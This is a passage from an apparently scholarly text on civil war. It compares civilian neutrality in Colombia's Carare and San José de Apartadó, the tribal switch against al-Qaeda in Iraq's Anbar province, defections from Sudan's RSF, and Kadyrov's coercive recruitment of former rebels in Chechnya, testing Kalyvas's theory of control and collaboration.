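Some villages have refused to help any armed group. Scholars call this civilian autonomy when a whole community organises it. If control produces collaboration, such refusal is hard to explain, because these villagers live within reach of people who can kill them. The best-known examples are two groups of Colombian farmers. The Peasant Workers' Association of the Carare (ATCC) negotiated its neutrality with guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army from 1987, and the peace community of San José de Apartadó declared its own in 1997.

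### Four choices in the Carare

The Carare is a river region of small farms in the Magdalena valley. The FARC guerrillas built a following there in the 1970s, and the army responded with identity cards, checkpoints and torture. From 1983 paramilitaries allied with drug traffickers and army units carried out massacres. *El orden desarmado* (Aguilera Peña, Restrepo Castañeda and Vargas Castillo, 2011) describes what residents called the law of silence. The armed groups banned large meetings and forbade people to bury the dead. One farmer recalled that when a body washed up on the river bank, people pushed it back into the current with a stick. Some families kept no roosters or dogs, because the noise would show where they lived.

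More than 500 peasants had been killed by 1987, according to *Asociación de Trabajadores Campesinos del Carare (ATCC)*, a profile by Right Livelihood, the foundation that gave the association an award in 1990. Military and paramilitary leaders then gave the survivors four choices: side with the army, join the guerrillas, leave or die.

Some residents, including Josué Vargas, who became the association's leader, wanted to form their own armed group, and an army captain had offered weapons. But every side had been killing peasants, so if they armed themselves against one, they would still face the others. The Adventists among the organisers also refused to have anything to do with guns. Kaplan's *Resisting War* (2017) describes how the discussion arrived at a "fifth option", in which the farmers would stay, run their own affairs and help none of the armed groups. They set out in motor canoes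 to tell the groups what they had decided.

On 21 May 1987 about fifty of them met FARC commanders. Vargas said later that some thirty had come only to watch the guerrillas kill the others or chase them away. The farmers set five conditions:

- The guerrillas would kill no more peasants.
- The peasants would give them no more food, transport or favours.
- The guerrillas would give no more orders.
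- They would stop visiting homes and holding political meetings.
- They would find themselves some work.

Three weeks later, a senior FARC commander accepted the first four in front of about 3,000 peasants. Meanwhile, the association had explained its position to ten generals. About 5,000 people attended a meeting with the army in July, after which the paramilitaries left two of the villages they had occupied. The armed groups also set the limits of the neutral area. The paramilitaries drew the line at a stream, while the guerrillas drew it at a mountain ridge and threatened to kill any association members who crossed it.

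### How refusal worked

A farmer who was the only one to refuse to carry supplies was likely to be killed. Villagers could refuse only when each believed the others would too, much like the cautious followers in Wood's model of El Salvador. The organisers first sounded people out one at a time, in secret, and later held mass meetings where everyone could see how many had joined. The association had no police and no punishments, and its agreement with the FARC even let anyone who wanted to help the guerrillas keep doing so.

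Aguilera Peña and colleagues think that refusing to help the armed groups reduced violence more than the talks that made the association famous. Most importantly, members stopped accusing one another to the armed groups, which therefore no longer got names from them.

Accusations still reached the armed groups, and the association looked into them. One member remembered cases in which guerrillas had already tied up a prisoner to kill him when people from the association arrived and asked what he had done. They argued that he could go to jail if he was guilty of something, but that nobody had the right to kill him. Such inquiries also make it harder for people to use an armed group against a creditor or a rival, as some did in Vietnam.

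Kalyvas's denunciation game shows how inquiries can deter denouncers without frightening them. He sets the value of a rival's death at 33 and of the denouncer's own life at 100. Suppose that the risk of retaliation is 10 percent and that the armed group kills half of the people denounced to it. Denouncing someone is then worth 0.5 × (33 − 10), or 11.5. If inquiries reduce the share killed to one in ten, it is worth only 2.3. A denouncer who would lose 5 in his neighbours' goodwill would go ahead in the first case but not in the second, because the loss would exceed the gain.

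The association also took over settling disputes. The FARC had won influence by judging disputes over boundaries and thefts, sometimes punishing the accused without hearing their side. Small assemblies now decided these cases, and the association's leaders estimated that they could resolve about 70 percent of the complaints they received. But from the late 1990s, some people who disliked a decision took their case back to an armed group.

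Talks with the armed groups depended on everyone giving the same account. The association's leaders ran the talks at first, but members in scattered hamlets later began to deal with commanders themselves and gave them different accounts. By 1996 the association was in danger of losing all contact with the armed groups.

Members also tried to say everything in public, so that nobody could suspect them of secretly favouring one side. When a journalist asked Vargas for a confidential account of abuses in the region, he gave it at the next assembly, in front of everyone. Early in 1990 Vargas publicly accused army officers of organising the paramilitaries, and another leader, Miguel Ángel Barajas, told the mayor and police commanders that he had written down the names of the killers and their backers. On 26 February paramilitaries killed both men in a restaurant in Cimitarra, along with another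 leader, Saúl Castañeda, and Silvia Duzán, a journalist filming a documentary for the BBC.

The association survived, but it could remain neutral only by keeping quiet about some of what it knew, and it stopped publicly exposing the paramilitaries' backers. It still recorded abuses and raised them in court or with the group responsible.

### Did the killing stop?

Aguilera Peña and colleagues counted 96 civilians killed in the association's hamlets between 1965 and 2009. They attributed 43 percent of these deaths to paramilitaries, 9 percent to the army and 6 percent to the FARC, and could not identify the killers in the rest. The total is a minimum, and it doesn't separate members from other residents, or deaths before 1987 from later ones.

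Their list of massacres gives some idea of the change. In the hamlet of La Corcovada, four massacres killed 25 people between July 1983 and March 1987. After the association was founded, the list includes one more massacre there, which killed four people in December 1988. A year later, another massacre killed five people at La India, the association's base.

However, killings also fell in the rest of the Carare and were close to zero by 1994. The paramilitaries had by then pushed the guerrillas back into the mountains, and Kalyvas's theory predicts few killings where one side is firmly in control. Aguilera Peña and colleagues credit both paramilitary control and the association for the decline. Forced disappearances are slightly better evidence of the association's effect, because they rose in the region in late 1987 and early 1988 but stayed low in the association's hamlets.

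A count of deaths cannot include the people the association saved, so for *Protecting civilians in civil war* (2013), Kaplan asked its conciliators about threats they had defused as well as killings. He concluded that the association's inquiries had been critical in limiting violence where other theories would have predicted that it would continue. The conciliators had reason to remember their successes, but some of these cases would be hard to explain without their intervention, since armed groups seldom release captives for no reason.

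Coca did more damage to the association than the murders of 1990. Armed groups promoted the crop in its area from the second half of the 1990s, and the association never managed to negotiate an agreement that kept coca out. Growers did business with the armed groups, which resumed recruiting, killing and settling disputes. The association tried to persuade growers to stop planting coca and supported eradicating it. In 2011 the association still covered 36 hamlets.

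### San José de Apartadó

San José lies in Urabá, in north-western Colombia, where guerrillas had been active since the 1970s. Paramilitaries arrived in 1996, and thousands of people fled. On 23 March 1997, farmers who did not want to leave signed a declaration of neutrality. They came from several villages. PBI-Canada's *PBI-Colombia accompanies the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó* (2023) puts their number at about 1,350, while WBEZ's *Colombian Peace Community survives despite violence from armed groups and government* puts it at about 800.

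Members may not carry weapons, sell or consume alcohol or drugs, or give any armed group information, supplies or other help. No armed group may enter the community's land. An elected council runs the community and can exclude people who break the rules, which are stricter than the ATCC's. The rules on armed groups also cover the army and the police, so the community refused to cooperate with state forces too, at a time when soldiers were working with the paramilitaries.

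The community suffered heavy losses for this. Tamera, a partner community in Portugal, says more than 200 members have been killed since 1997, most of them by paramilitaries and the armed forces. That equals about 15 percent of the founding membership by the larger estimate and 25 percent by the smaller, although people have joined and left since. Tamera is a sympathetic source, but nobody disputes that the losses were severe. The guerrillas killed members too. Colombia Support Network's *Threats and Controls Dressed Up as Peace Dialogs* quotes a ruling by Colombia's transitional justice court that FARC fighters murdered two members in late 1997 after accusing them of assaulting peasants from outside the community.

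Foreign witnesses have not stopped such attacks. Unarmed volunteers from Peace Brigades International have accompanied the community since 1999. On 21 February 2005, about 60 paramilitaries and soldiers from the army's 17th Brigade killed eight people, including seven community members, in two villages five hours from the main settlement. According to Piquer Romo (2025), the Americas director of Amnesty International, it was the sixth massacre the community had suffered. Witnesses may still have saved lives, since fear of publicity can lead an attacker to choose a remote village or not attack at all, and there is no record of attacks that never happened.

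The community secured the chance to stay on its land and is still there, but it remains in danger. In March 2024, Nallely Sepúlveda, 30, and Edinson David, 15, were murdered. University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The right to live in peace* notes that both Colombia's Constitutional Court and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had called for the community's protection. In December 2025, PBI-Canada's *PBI-Colombia accompanies Peace Community of San José de Apartadó* reported that threats were intensifying. Local organisers are at risk throughout the country. Justice for Colombia's *Colombia human rights update September 2026* counted 121 social activists killed in the first nine months of 2026.

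### Who refuses, and who only bargains

Many Colombian villages suffered as much as these two but never refused any armed group. Juan Masullo argued in his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Civilian Noncooperation with Armed Groups* (2017), that a village must both want to refuse and be able to. Villagers start wanting to refuse when helping the armed group that rules the area no longer keeps them safe. They are able to refuse if they have organised before, and often if they have outside help, for example from the Church.

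The Carare fits this account. In 1981, after FARC guerrillas executed a popular man as an informer, angry villagers drove the eight killers out of the settlement. In January 1984, soldiers and paramilitaries murdered eight people in the hamlet of Vuelta Acuña, and about 700 residents left for the city of Barrancabermeja, where they occupied the courthouse. Neither protest led to a lasting organisation, and the massacres went on. People in the Carare had wanted the killing to stop, and had acted together against it, for years before they found a way to sustain their collective action.

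Kaplan's book uses statistics as well as fieldwork to look for a more general effect. InterAction's *Resisting War*, a summary of a panel discussion of the book, reports that violence was about 25 percent lower in some cases where communities were better organised. This figure isn't an average for all organised villages. Armed groups may also have cared less about the places where organisations survived, which could explain some of the difference.

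A village's organisation can also help an armed group. Most Colombian villages have a junta, a council that settles disputes and provides local services. *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War*, a study of a programme to improve local justice, points out that the FARC and other groups tried to co-opt the juntas and often succeeded. Rubin similarly found that close-knit villages in the Philippines were slightly more likely to be under rebel influence.

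Ana Arjona's *Rebelocracy* (2016) uses interviews and surveys from dozens of Colombian communities to study how armed groups governed. Some groups regulated almost everything, including quarrels between neighbours and people's private conduct, which Arjona calls rebelocracy. Others kept to taxes and security, which she calls aliocracy. A group that expected to stay usually preferred rebelocracy, but it was more likely to settle for aliocracy where people already had trusted and effective ways of resolving disputes. These communities had little need for an armed group to settle their disputes, and they could resist together if it tried to force them to accept that role.

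Under aliocracy, people still pay the armed group's taxes and obey its security rules, so they are collaborating in Kalyvas's sense. Strong institutions therefore seem to limit collaboration much more often than they end it. The ATCC's assemblies served the same function as the institutions Arjona studied, but the association also asked its members to give the armed groups nothing.

### When armed groups tolerate refusal

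An armed group that accepts a village's neutrality loses food and information, but so does its rival. The bargain is attractive if neither side can be sure of winning the village and both trust the villagers to keep their word. This was roughly the situation in the Carare in 1987, and the need for trust explains why the association put so much effort into openness. A group gains less from the bargain if it expects to win the village, and nothing if it thinks the neutrality is a cover for the enemy.

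Members of an armed group can also disagree about how to treat civilians. Kaplan (2013) argued in *Nudging Armed Groups* that a public protest can influence fighters who support their group's cause but dislike its treatment of civilians. These fighters may have kept quiet because each feared being the only one to object. When a whole village protests in front of them, they know their comrades heard it too, and they can start an argument about it back in camp. Kaplan expected this to work with groups that have some discipline and are divided over violence, but it fails with groups that would rather destroy a defiant community than talk to it.

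The Carare therefore supports one part of Kalyvas's theory and contradicts another. If armed groups need civilians to give them names in order to kill selectively, a community that stops giving names should have fewer killings, and this seems to have happened. But the theory also holds that people help whoever controls their area, and many members of the association did not help the paramilitaries who dominated theirs in the 1990s. Kalyvas assumes that each villager decides alone and takes the danger as given, whereas the farmers of the Carare changed the danger by deciding together. They still wanted above all to survive, so their case is stronger evidence against the link between control and collaboration than against survival as the motive behind it.

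The ATCC's experience suggests that such communities survive where armed groups gain more from tolerance than from force. It lost its leaders when it threatened to expose powerful people and was safer once it stopped. San José's survival is harder to explain this way, because armed groups used force against the community repeatedly for almost thirty years and it outlasted them doing so. Its members could have left, as thousands of their neighbours did. Leaving would have meant losing their farms, so fear and interest explain part of their decision, but people who buried so many of their companions probably didn't stay only because it was the safest thing to do.

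Neither case shows how often refusal succeeds. Both communities are famous because they lasted, and researchers would probably not have written about a village that declared itself neutral and was empty a month later.

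## Anbar in Iraq: when communities turn on the group that rules them

The Sunni tribes of Anbar, a desert province in western Iraq, changed sides, whereas the farmers of the Carare refused to help any armed group. After the American invasion of 2003, many of the tribes fought the occupation alongside al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI), the jihadist group that later became the Islamic State. *The Anbar Awakening* (McCary 2009) calls this alliance a marriage of convenience. By 2008 most of the tribes had joined the Americans and driven AQI out of the province's towns.

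The successful revolt began in September 2006 in Ramadi, the provincial capital, where AQI's fighters could move almost anywhere. This seems to contradict the theory that control produces collaboration, because people who mainly want to survive would be unlikely to attack the strongest group in town.

### Stolen income and murdered tribesmen

AQI took over the business that many tribes lived on. Benraad traces the revolt to 2005, when the tribes lost control of reconstruction contracts and the profits from smuggling, robbery and the black market. The Albu Mahal tribe smuggled goods across the Syrian border. Sattar Abu Risha, the sheikh who later led the Ramadi alliance, reputedly ran a gang of highway bandits.

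AQI also killed tribesmen and tried to impose a strict form of Islamic law, according to Musings on Iraq (2008), a blog about the war. Popular accounts add that its fighters forced tribal women to marry them. This may have happened, but killings and lost income are much more prominent in the evidence on the early revolts.

Anger at AQI existed before the tribes turned on it in 2006, so anger alone cannot explain why they turned then. Knarr, Alford and colleagues (2015) found in *Al Sahawa* that people in Fallujah resented AQI's rule by the summer of 2004. Some clerics preached against the group. One of them, al-Assafi, recalls in Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Anbar Awakening* that AQI killed many people in response, drowning some in the river and beheading others in the desert.

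### Four revolts that failed

If anger had been enough, the tribes should have thrown AQI out in 2004 or 2005. They tried. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, in *Testing the Surge* (2012), used interviews with American officers to reconstruct four attempts:

| Revolt | Began | American help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albu Nimr tribe | Early 2004 | A dozen Special Forces soldiers | AQI killed many tribesmen and the alliance collapsed |
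| Hamza Brigade, mostly Albu Mahal | Spring 2005 | Very little | AQI drove it out of the border town of al-Qaim by September |
| Desert Protectors | Autumn 2005 | Training, weapons and a joint operation | About a third resigned when told to serve away from home, and the programme largely ended |
| Anbar People's Council | November 2005 | The Americans accepted its police recruits but did not protect its leaders | AQI killed almost half of the 17 founding elders, and the council disbanded within about two months |

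Biddle and colleagues concluded that at least three of the four failed because the rebels could not withstand AQI's counterattacks. These deals had also included money, so a lack of it does not explain the failures.

Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who had both worked in Anbar during the war, disputed parts of this history in a 2013 exchange of letters. They pointed out that AQI never recovered around al-Qaim after the Desert Protectors and the Americans defeated it there, and that many of the Protectors later served in the local police. The third revolt was therefore at least a local success, with a single battalion of Marines in the area. It also supports the argument about protection, because it was the revolt with the most American help.

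The Anbar People's Council is a less certain case. Lindsay and Long doubted that it had ever asked for American support. Smith and MacFarland, two American officers who served in Ramadi later in 2006, wrote that it had intended to resist the Americans as well as AQI. They also blamed tribal feuds for its weakness. The council had few men and many internal quarrels, so it might have collapsed even if American troops had guarded its leaders.

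### What changed in Ramadi

MacFarland's brigade took over Ramadi in June 2006. The area had more than three times as many attacks per person as any other in Iraq. It was supposed to have 3,386 policemen, but fewer than 100 were on duty on a typical day, and they were too frightened to patrol.

Previous American officers had told the sheikhs that the troops would soon leave and the tribes would have to look after their own security. MacFarland's officers promised to stay until they had defeated AQI. The Greek villagers of 1949 had waited for the same assurance before they gave the army any information.

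The brigade backed up the promise in several ways:

- From July it set up outposts inside the city, so that soldiers lived in disputed neighbourhoods and no longer drove in from large bases on the outskirts.
- It planned to guard the most important sheikhs directly, with armoured vehicles on the roads to their neighbourhoods.
- It gave members of tribal militias police uniforms and let them serve on their own tribe's land, which removed the complaint that had broken up the Desert Protectors.
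- It moved police recruitment to a safer base and told only friendly sheikhs when to send their men. A bomber had killed dozens of recruits in January, but nearly 4,000 men joined between June and December without such an attack.

AQI attacked the outposts in strength and lost many fighters, especially in a citywide battle on 24 July. On 21 August, it killed an influential sheikh and kept his body for four days, which prevented a proper Muslim burial. MacFarland called the murder AQI's "decisive miscalculation". According to Stars and Stripes, a group of sheikhs formed the alliance known as the Anbar Awakening shortly after the killing.

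But AQI had murdered sheikhs before, and those murders had destroyed the Anbar People's Council. The outrage was probably much the same both times. The big difference in August 2006 was that the surviving sheikhs could turn to soldiers who lived nearby and had just won a battle. Smith and MacFarland naturally emphasise their own brigade's role, but the earlier failures make their explanation more convincing.

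Kalyvas's rule for when people defect can accommodate this. In the earlier example, a villager who gains 10 from defecting and loses 100 if caught defects only if the risk of getting caught is below about 9 percent. That assumes obedience is safe. If the ruling group also kills one in five of the people who obey it, he loses an average of 20 by obeying, and he will defect if the risk is below about 27 percent. AQI's predation therefore raised the risk that people would accept. It could produce revolts even where AQI was strong, but they were likely to fail until someone made defection less dangerous.

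McCary gave a different explanation. According to a summary in Musings on Iraq (2009), he thought that the sheikhs had changed their minds about who was a friend and who was a threat, and that they expected the Americans to leave. This seems to contradict MacFarland's account of the promise to stay. Both could be right if the sheikhs wanted the Americans to stay long enough to defeat AQI but not long enough to rule Anbar. But a change of mind does not explain why the tribes that turned against AQI in 2004 and 2005 failed.

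### Did the switch reduce the violence?

In *Anbar's Illusions*, Malkasian describes seven months of heavy fighting after the alliance formed. The movement spread to Baghdad and other provinces in 2007 under the name Sons of Iraq. It had about 100,000 members by the end of the year, and the Americans paid them $300 a month each.

Meanwhile, about 30,000 extra American troops served in Iraq between February 2007 and July 2008, a reinforcement known as the surge. Their commander, General David Petraeus, made it standard practice to station soldiers in neighbourhoods, as MacFarland had done. American military deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 a month to about 500. The Week's *Anbar reverts to Iraqi control* reported that insurgent attacks in Anbar had dropped by more than 90 percent by the time the Americans handed the province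 to Iraqi control in 2008.

Biddle and colleagues used 193,264 military reports of violent incidents and interviews with 70 officers to find out whether the extra troops, the tribes' switch or both had caused the decline. The officers said when the Sons of Iraq had first appeared in 38 areas. For each area, the researchers measured how fast violence was changing in the three months before that date and the three months after, as a percentage of the area's worst month. In an area whose worst month had 200 incidents, a fall of 5 points means 10 fewer incidents each month.

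| Areas | Number | Trend improved after the Sons of Iraq appeared | Average monthly change before | Average monthly change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 24 | −2.5 points | −5.8 points |
| Baghdad and Anbar | 24 | 17 | −1.9 | −7.0 |
| Violence above half its peak | 15 | 14 | +6.9 | −10.9 |
| Violence still rising | 19 | 19 | +7.1 | −9.8 |

They estimated that if violence had kept falling at the earlier rate, Iraq would have been about as violent at the end of the surge as in mid-2006. They concluded that both the surge and the Sons of Iraq were necessary. The Sons of Iraq removed many insurgents from the fight and told the Americans where to find the rest, while the Americans kept the group's members alive long enough to do so. Only three of the 38 areas clearly supported the view that the surge could have succeeded alone.

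The main weakness of this test is that violence was falling across Iraq at the same time. An area where violence was still rising in early 2007 would probably have improved later that year even without the Sons of Iraq, so the last row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears. The overall result, in which 24 of 38 areas did better after the switch, is also modest. If each area had been equally likely to do better or worse, there would still have been about a 7 percent chance of at least 24 doing better.

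The Sons of Iraq first appeared in eight of the 38 areas in 2008, when violence was already declining nationally. These areas provide a partial check on the group's effect, and the trend improved after its arrival in only three of them. The weaker result may be because there was less violence left to reduce, but it is also what one would expect if some of the improvement in 2007 had other causes.

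### Other reasons for the decline

In *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues raised the related objection that violence was already falling in eight of the 24 supporting areas before the Sons of Iraq appeared. If those eight no longer count as support, only 42 percent of the 38 areas support the theory. Biddle and colleagues replied that their critics had re-examined only areas that supported the theory, so the share could only go down. Biddle's team had also tried periods from one to twelve months, and violence fell faster after the switch each time.

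Hagan and colleagues gave more credit to Muqtada al-Sadr, a Shiite cleric whose militia had driven Sunnis out of much of Baghdad. He declared a ceasefire at the end of August 2007, and recorded civilian deaths across Iraq fell from 2,390 that month to 1,287 in September. But more than 500 of the August deaths came from a single attack on Yazidi communities in the north, where his militia did not operate. Without that attack, the drop is about half as large. The ceasefire probably helped, but Sadr may have declared it partly because the tribes' switch had freed American troops to fight him.

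According to another explanation, the killing stopped because Sunnis and Shiites no longer lived in the same neighbourhoods. This cannot be the main reason in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni. In Baghdad, Shiite militias that had emptied mixed neighbourhoods went on to attack Sunni ones next door, and many Sunni areas were still left when the violence fell.

The surge's contribution is the hardest to establish. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, found that violence had generally peaked before the surge began. Biddle and colleagues dated the national decline to May 2007, but even they found that violence began to fall eight months earlier in Sunni areas than in mixed ones. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Illusions of Victory* notes that the surge extended the tours of Marines already in Anbar without adding new Marines.

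Lindsay and Long therefore argued that the tribes had needed American firepower and a willingness to make deals, but not reinforcements. Their argument is persuasive for Anbar, which already had five times as many regular American troops per person as Baghdad. It is less persuasive for the rest of the country, where soldiers were scarcer and most of the Sons of Iraq joined after the surge had begun. Biddle and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of adding troops from the effect of stationing them among the population. The evidence that American protection mattered is stronger than the evidence that it required any particular number of troops.

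### Civilians, sheikhs and armed men

McCary stressed that several sheikhs in Anbar turned on AQI and took their tribes with them, and that the general population did not turn on it by itself. Kalyvas's model of individual villagers therefore fits only part of what happened.

A civilian can often switch sides in secret. He can report a roadside bomb and behave as before, and if he keeps quiet, nobody may notice him. But he usually knows only what he sees near his home, and he has no guards to protect him if a neighbour betrays him.

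A sheikh has to switch sides more or less openly, because his value to his new allies depends on bringing his followers, and this makes him an obvious target. AQI killed founders of the Anbar People's Council within weeks, and a bomb killed Sattar in 2007, when his movement was winning. A sheikh also has more to gain than his followers, such as contracts, police jobs to hand out and his old share of the smuggling trade. The choices of a few sheikhs are therefore poor evidence of what thousands of tribesmen wanted, though the tribesmen still had to decide whether to follow.

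Armed units that switch sides bring weapons and knowledge, and they can defend themselves for a while. Many of the Sons of Iraq had been insurgents, so they could identify AQI's members and safe houses, much as former guerrillas had done for the paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja. Every unit that switched made it more dangerous for the others to hold out. But men who have killed the other side's soldiers need to know that side won't arrest or shoot them when they join it, so a ceasefire or an amnesty can matter more to them than pay.

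The Sons of Iraq made their agreements with American officers. They had not come to support the Shiite-led government, and many of their leaders wanted its forces to stay out of their areas. Biddle and colleagues found no evidence that better public services had won anyone over. Sunnis in Baghdad also had reason to fear Sadr's militia, which was not going to leave Iraq, and some may have joined the Sons of Iraq mainly to get American help against it.

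### Predation, decline or payment

AQI was killing people in Anbar and taking over their income by 2005 at the latest, a year or more before the alliance in Ramadi. The Americans had also tried paying sheikhs before 2006. *Musings on Iraq* explains that sheikhs could take the money and carry on as before, and that paying one sheikh often had no effect on the others.

AQI's military decline came mostly after the switch. It had suffered losses in Ramadi that summer but was not close to defeat in Iraq as a whole. When the Sons of Iraq appeared in the 38 areas, violence there was still at 97 percent of its pre-surge level. That figure includes violence by other groups, so it only roughly measures the insurgents' strength, but it doesn't suggest that the Sunni insurgents joined because they had already lost.

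The order seems to be different in Sudan, where the army has fought the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group based in Darfur, since April 2023. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) reports that senior RSF commanders have recently defected almost every week, some with hundreds of fighters. Those who left in November 2026 included the RSF's director of counterintelligence, who belongs to the same tribe as its leader, Mohammed Dagalo.

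In Sudan, the army announced an amnesty within days of the start of the war, but the first major defection took place only in October 2024, so the amnesty alone was not enough. Defections became much more frequent in 2026, as the army advanced towards Darfur. Cameron Hudson, a former American official, thinks commanders are leaving to save themselves as the RSF's prospects get worse. He describes the RSF as a largely tribal alliance held together by money, which would make it easier to break up than a group with a shared ideology. Alan Boswell of the International Crisis Group also points to the resources behind the army's efforts to attract commanders, though nobody has published figures showing how much payment matters.

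Military decline does not explain every case. Abu Aqla Kaikel, the 2024 defector, left before the army retook the capital, Khartoum, and his departure helped the army do so. RSF predation on the defectors' own communities is not a prominent complaint either. One commander who left in October 2026 accused Dagalo of concentrating power among his relatives, a dispute over who benefits from RSF rule.

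Most of these commanders are also in a different position from the sheikhs of Anbar. The RSF is accused of genocide in Darfur, where some of the commanders fought, and many Sudanese fear that those who defect to the army will never stand trial. For a commander with such a record, the amnesty is valuable only while the army still needs him, so he has a reason to leave before the RSF collapses.

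## Chechnya: fighting for the other side's army

In the early 2000s, thousands of Chechens, many of them former rebels, took Russia's side, even though its previous war in Chechnya, in 1994–96, had killed tens of thousands of Chechens. Unlike the foreign army that the tribes of Anbar allied with, which expected to go home, Russia meant to stay. By about 2005, these Chechens had replaced Russian troops as the main force fighting the insurgents.

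### If identity fixes loyalty

An ethnic war looks like the hardest case for the theory that control produces collaboration. A Chechen could not change his ethnicity the way a villager in the Argolid could hide or change his politics, and the rebels claimed to be fighting for all Chechens. If identity fixes loyalty, an army that captures a Chechen village should be obeyed only while its soldiers are watching. It also has reason to turn away anyone who offers to fight for it, because he might be a spy.

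In *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2008) objected that this treats an ethnic group as a single actor whose members keep the same loyalties throughout a war. He defined ethnic defection as joining an organisation that opposes the national aspirations of one's own ethnic group and ending up fighting other members of that group. The definition covers only people who take up arms, so it leaves out the much larger number who pay taxes or inform.

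He argued that territorial control and earlier violence by the insurgents are the best predictors of ethnic defection. Control lets an army reach people, and insurgent violence gives some of them a death to avenge. They also need someone to defect to. In his view, defection often starts with an organisation that wants collaborators and has the resources to recruit and manage them, rather than with individuals who change their minds.

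Turkey's war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) is one of his examples. *Defected and Loyal* (Souleimanov, Aliyev and Ratelle 2016) cites him as observing that hundreds of PKK fighters defected to the Turkish state, and that the PKK killed thousands of suspected defectors to deter others. These killings complicate his second predictor, because insurgent violence may drive people to the state, but insurgents may also kill most where people are already leaving them.

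### Akhmad Kadyrov's recruits

After the Russian army withdrew in 1996, the Chechens who had beaten it split. Jihadists under Shamil Basayev rejected the secular government of President Aslan Maskhadov, and the two camps fought in 1998 and 1999. Akhmad Kadyrov, the republic's chief mufti and a Sufi, had supported independence in the first war but sided with Russia in the second. In June 2000 Moscow put him in charge of Chechnya's administration. President Vladimir Putin said that Kadyrov's contacts with people still resisting would be useful.

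Kadyrov used his rebel contacts to build a paramilitary force, the kadyrovtsy. He focused on recruiting commanders he knew, who usually brought their men with them, often from their own clan. In 2001 Russia's deputy prosecutor estimated that 60 percent of the men in the Chechen Interior Ministry in Grozny were former insurgents, and as many as 80 percent in some districts. He was complaining about poor vetting, so he had no reason to understate the figure. Some of the men may also have fought only in the first war.

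Souleimanov and colleagues describe several reasons for joining Kadyrov's forces. Some recruits wanted revenge on the insurgents, and others needed money in a ruined republic with hardly any jobs. Safety seems to have mattered a great deal. Russia's amnesties excluded men who had fought, and federal troops often ignored the amnesties and seized dozens of former insurgents every month. A rebel who went home to his family could easily disappear. If he joined Kadyrov, he got an identity card, a weapon, often a car, and a promise of safety. As in the Argolid, staying out of the war was not clearly safer than fighting in it.

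### Hostages

Kadyrov's men pressured other rebels by detaining their relatives. In late February 2004 a column of more than 100 vehicles, supported by helicopters, drove into the Nozhay-Yurt district to find Magomed Khambiyev, Maskhadov's defence minister. Caucasian Knot's *Memorial* (2004) relays a Russian human rights organisation's account of the operation. The troops detained almost half the residents of one village. They also seized women of the family who had married and moved away, and took two medical students named Khambiyev out of class. Officials counted 16 detainees, while relatives and residents put the number between 40 and 200. Intermediaries then told Khambiyev what would happen to his relatives if he held out, and he surrendered.

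The method did not always work. In December 2004, forces under Ramzan Kadyrov, who had risen to power after his father's assassination that May, detained eight of Maskhadov's relatives. Seven of them disappeared, according to Human Rights Watch, but Maskhadov did not surrender.

Khambiyev's surrender complicates the idea that collaboration depends on who controls the place where a person is. He was hiding in the mountains, out of the army's reach, but his relatives lived in villages that the army could enter whenever it liked, and its control there was enough to make him surrender.

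### No way back

A man forced to change sides may change back when he gets the chance. To find out how Kadyrov prevented this, Souleimanov and colleagues interviewed three former members of his forces and the Chechen police, 12 émigrés with first-hand experience, and eight scholars, journalists and human rights workers.

The interviewees said the most common method was again to threaten the family. By one account, a recruit had to bring three other people, usually relatives, and Kadyrov's men killed all four if his story turned out to be false. They also killed relatives of men who rejoined the rebels or merely gave them food or medicine.

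Commanders also made new recruits kill, sending them without masks to attack a suspected insurgent or an insurgent's relatives, sometimes in the recruit's own village. Chechens called this taking blood upon oneself. Under the custom of blood feud, the victim's family then had a duty to take revenge on the killer or his relatives. When a former rebel killed an insurgent in combat, Kadyrov's people made sure that the dead man's family learned who had killed him. Sometimes they did this by publicly awarding the killer a medal or a flat, which many interviewees called the "kiss of death".

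In Kalyvas's denunciation game, fear of revenge deters villagers from informing. Kadyrov's commanders used the same fear to make their men depend on him, by giving them so many enemies that they could not survive without his protection.

The threat to relatives can also deter defection. The committed man in the earlier example gains 50 from defecting. A Chechen who went back to the mountains might avoid capture for years, but his family could not. If he is certain to lose relatives whose lives he values at 100, he loses more than he gains by going back, even if nobody catches him.

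The interviewees said that hardly anyone went back to the insurgents. They may be right, but the authorities had strong reasons to hide such cases, and most of the interviewees were living abroad. The insurgents were losing by then, so there was less reason to return. Men in other wars returned more often. Some former PKK fighters left the Turkish side to rejoin the PKK, and members of the Sons of Iraq returned to the insurgents.

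Chechen authorities continued to punish families after the worst of the war was over. According to openDemocracy's *Chechnya the torchings*, security forces burned the houses of at least two dozen families in 2008 and 2009 because the families had relatives among the alleged insurgents. Memorial reports that after a more recent attack, Ramzan Kadyrov told his police to punish the closest relatives of those supposedly involved first, then cousins and second cousins if necessary.

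All this probably did not make the recruits believe in Russia's cause. JAMnews' *Chechnya's recruitment machine* describes how Kadyrov has largely kept his most loyal units away from the front in Ukraine and replaced combat losses with ordinary residents, many of whom signed up under pressure. CACI Analyst's *Kadyrov's Chechnya* argues that Kadyrov's own loyalty depends mainly on Moscow's continued patronage.

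### Russian sweeps and Chechen sweeps

Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents*, tested whether Chechen soldiers were better than Russian soldiers at suppressing the insurgency by comparing sweeps of villages for suspects between 2000 and 2005. Russian troops carried out some sweeps alone, and pro-Russian Chechens carried out others. Because both groups conducted similar raids, Lyall could look for the effect of who carried out a raid separately from the effect of the raid itself.

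Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 percent after Chechen operations, relative to Russian ones. This is hard to explain by ethnic solidarity, which should have led Chechen soldiers to go easy on the rebels, or made villagers angrier at their treachery than at a Russian raid. Lyall also found it hard to attribute the difference to tactics.

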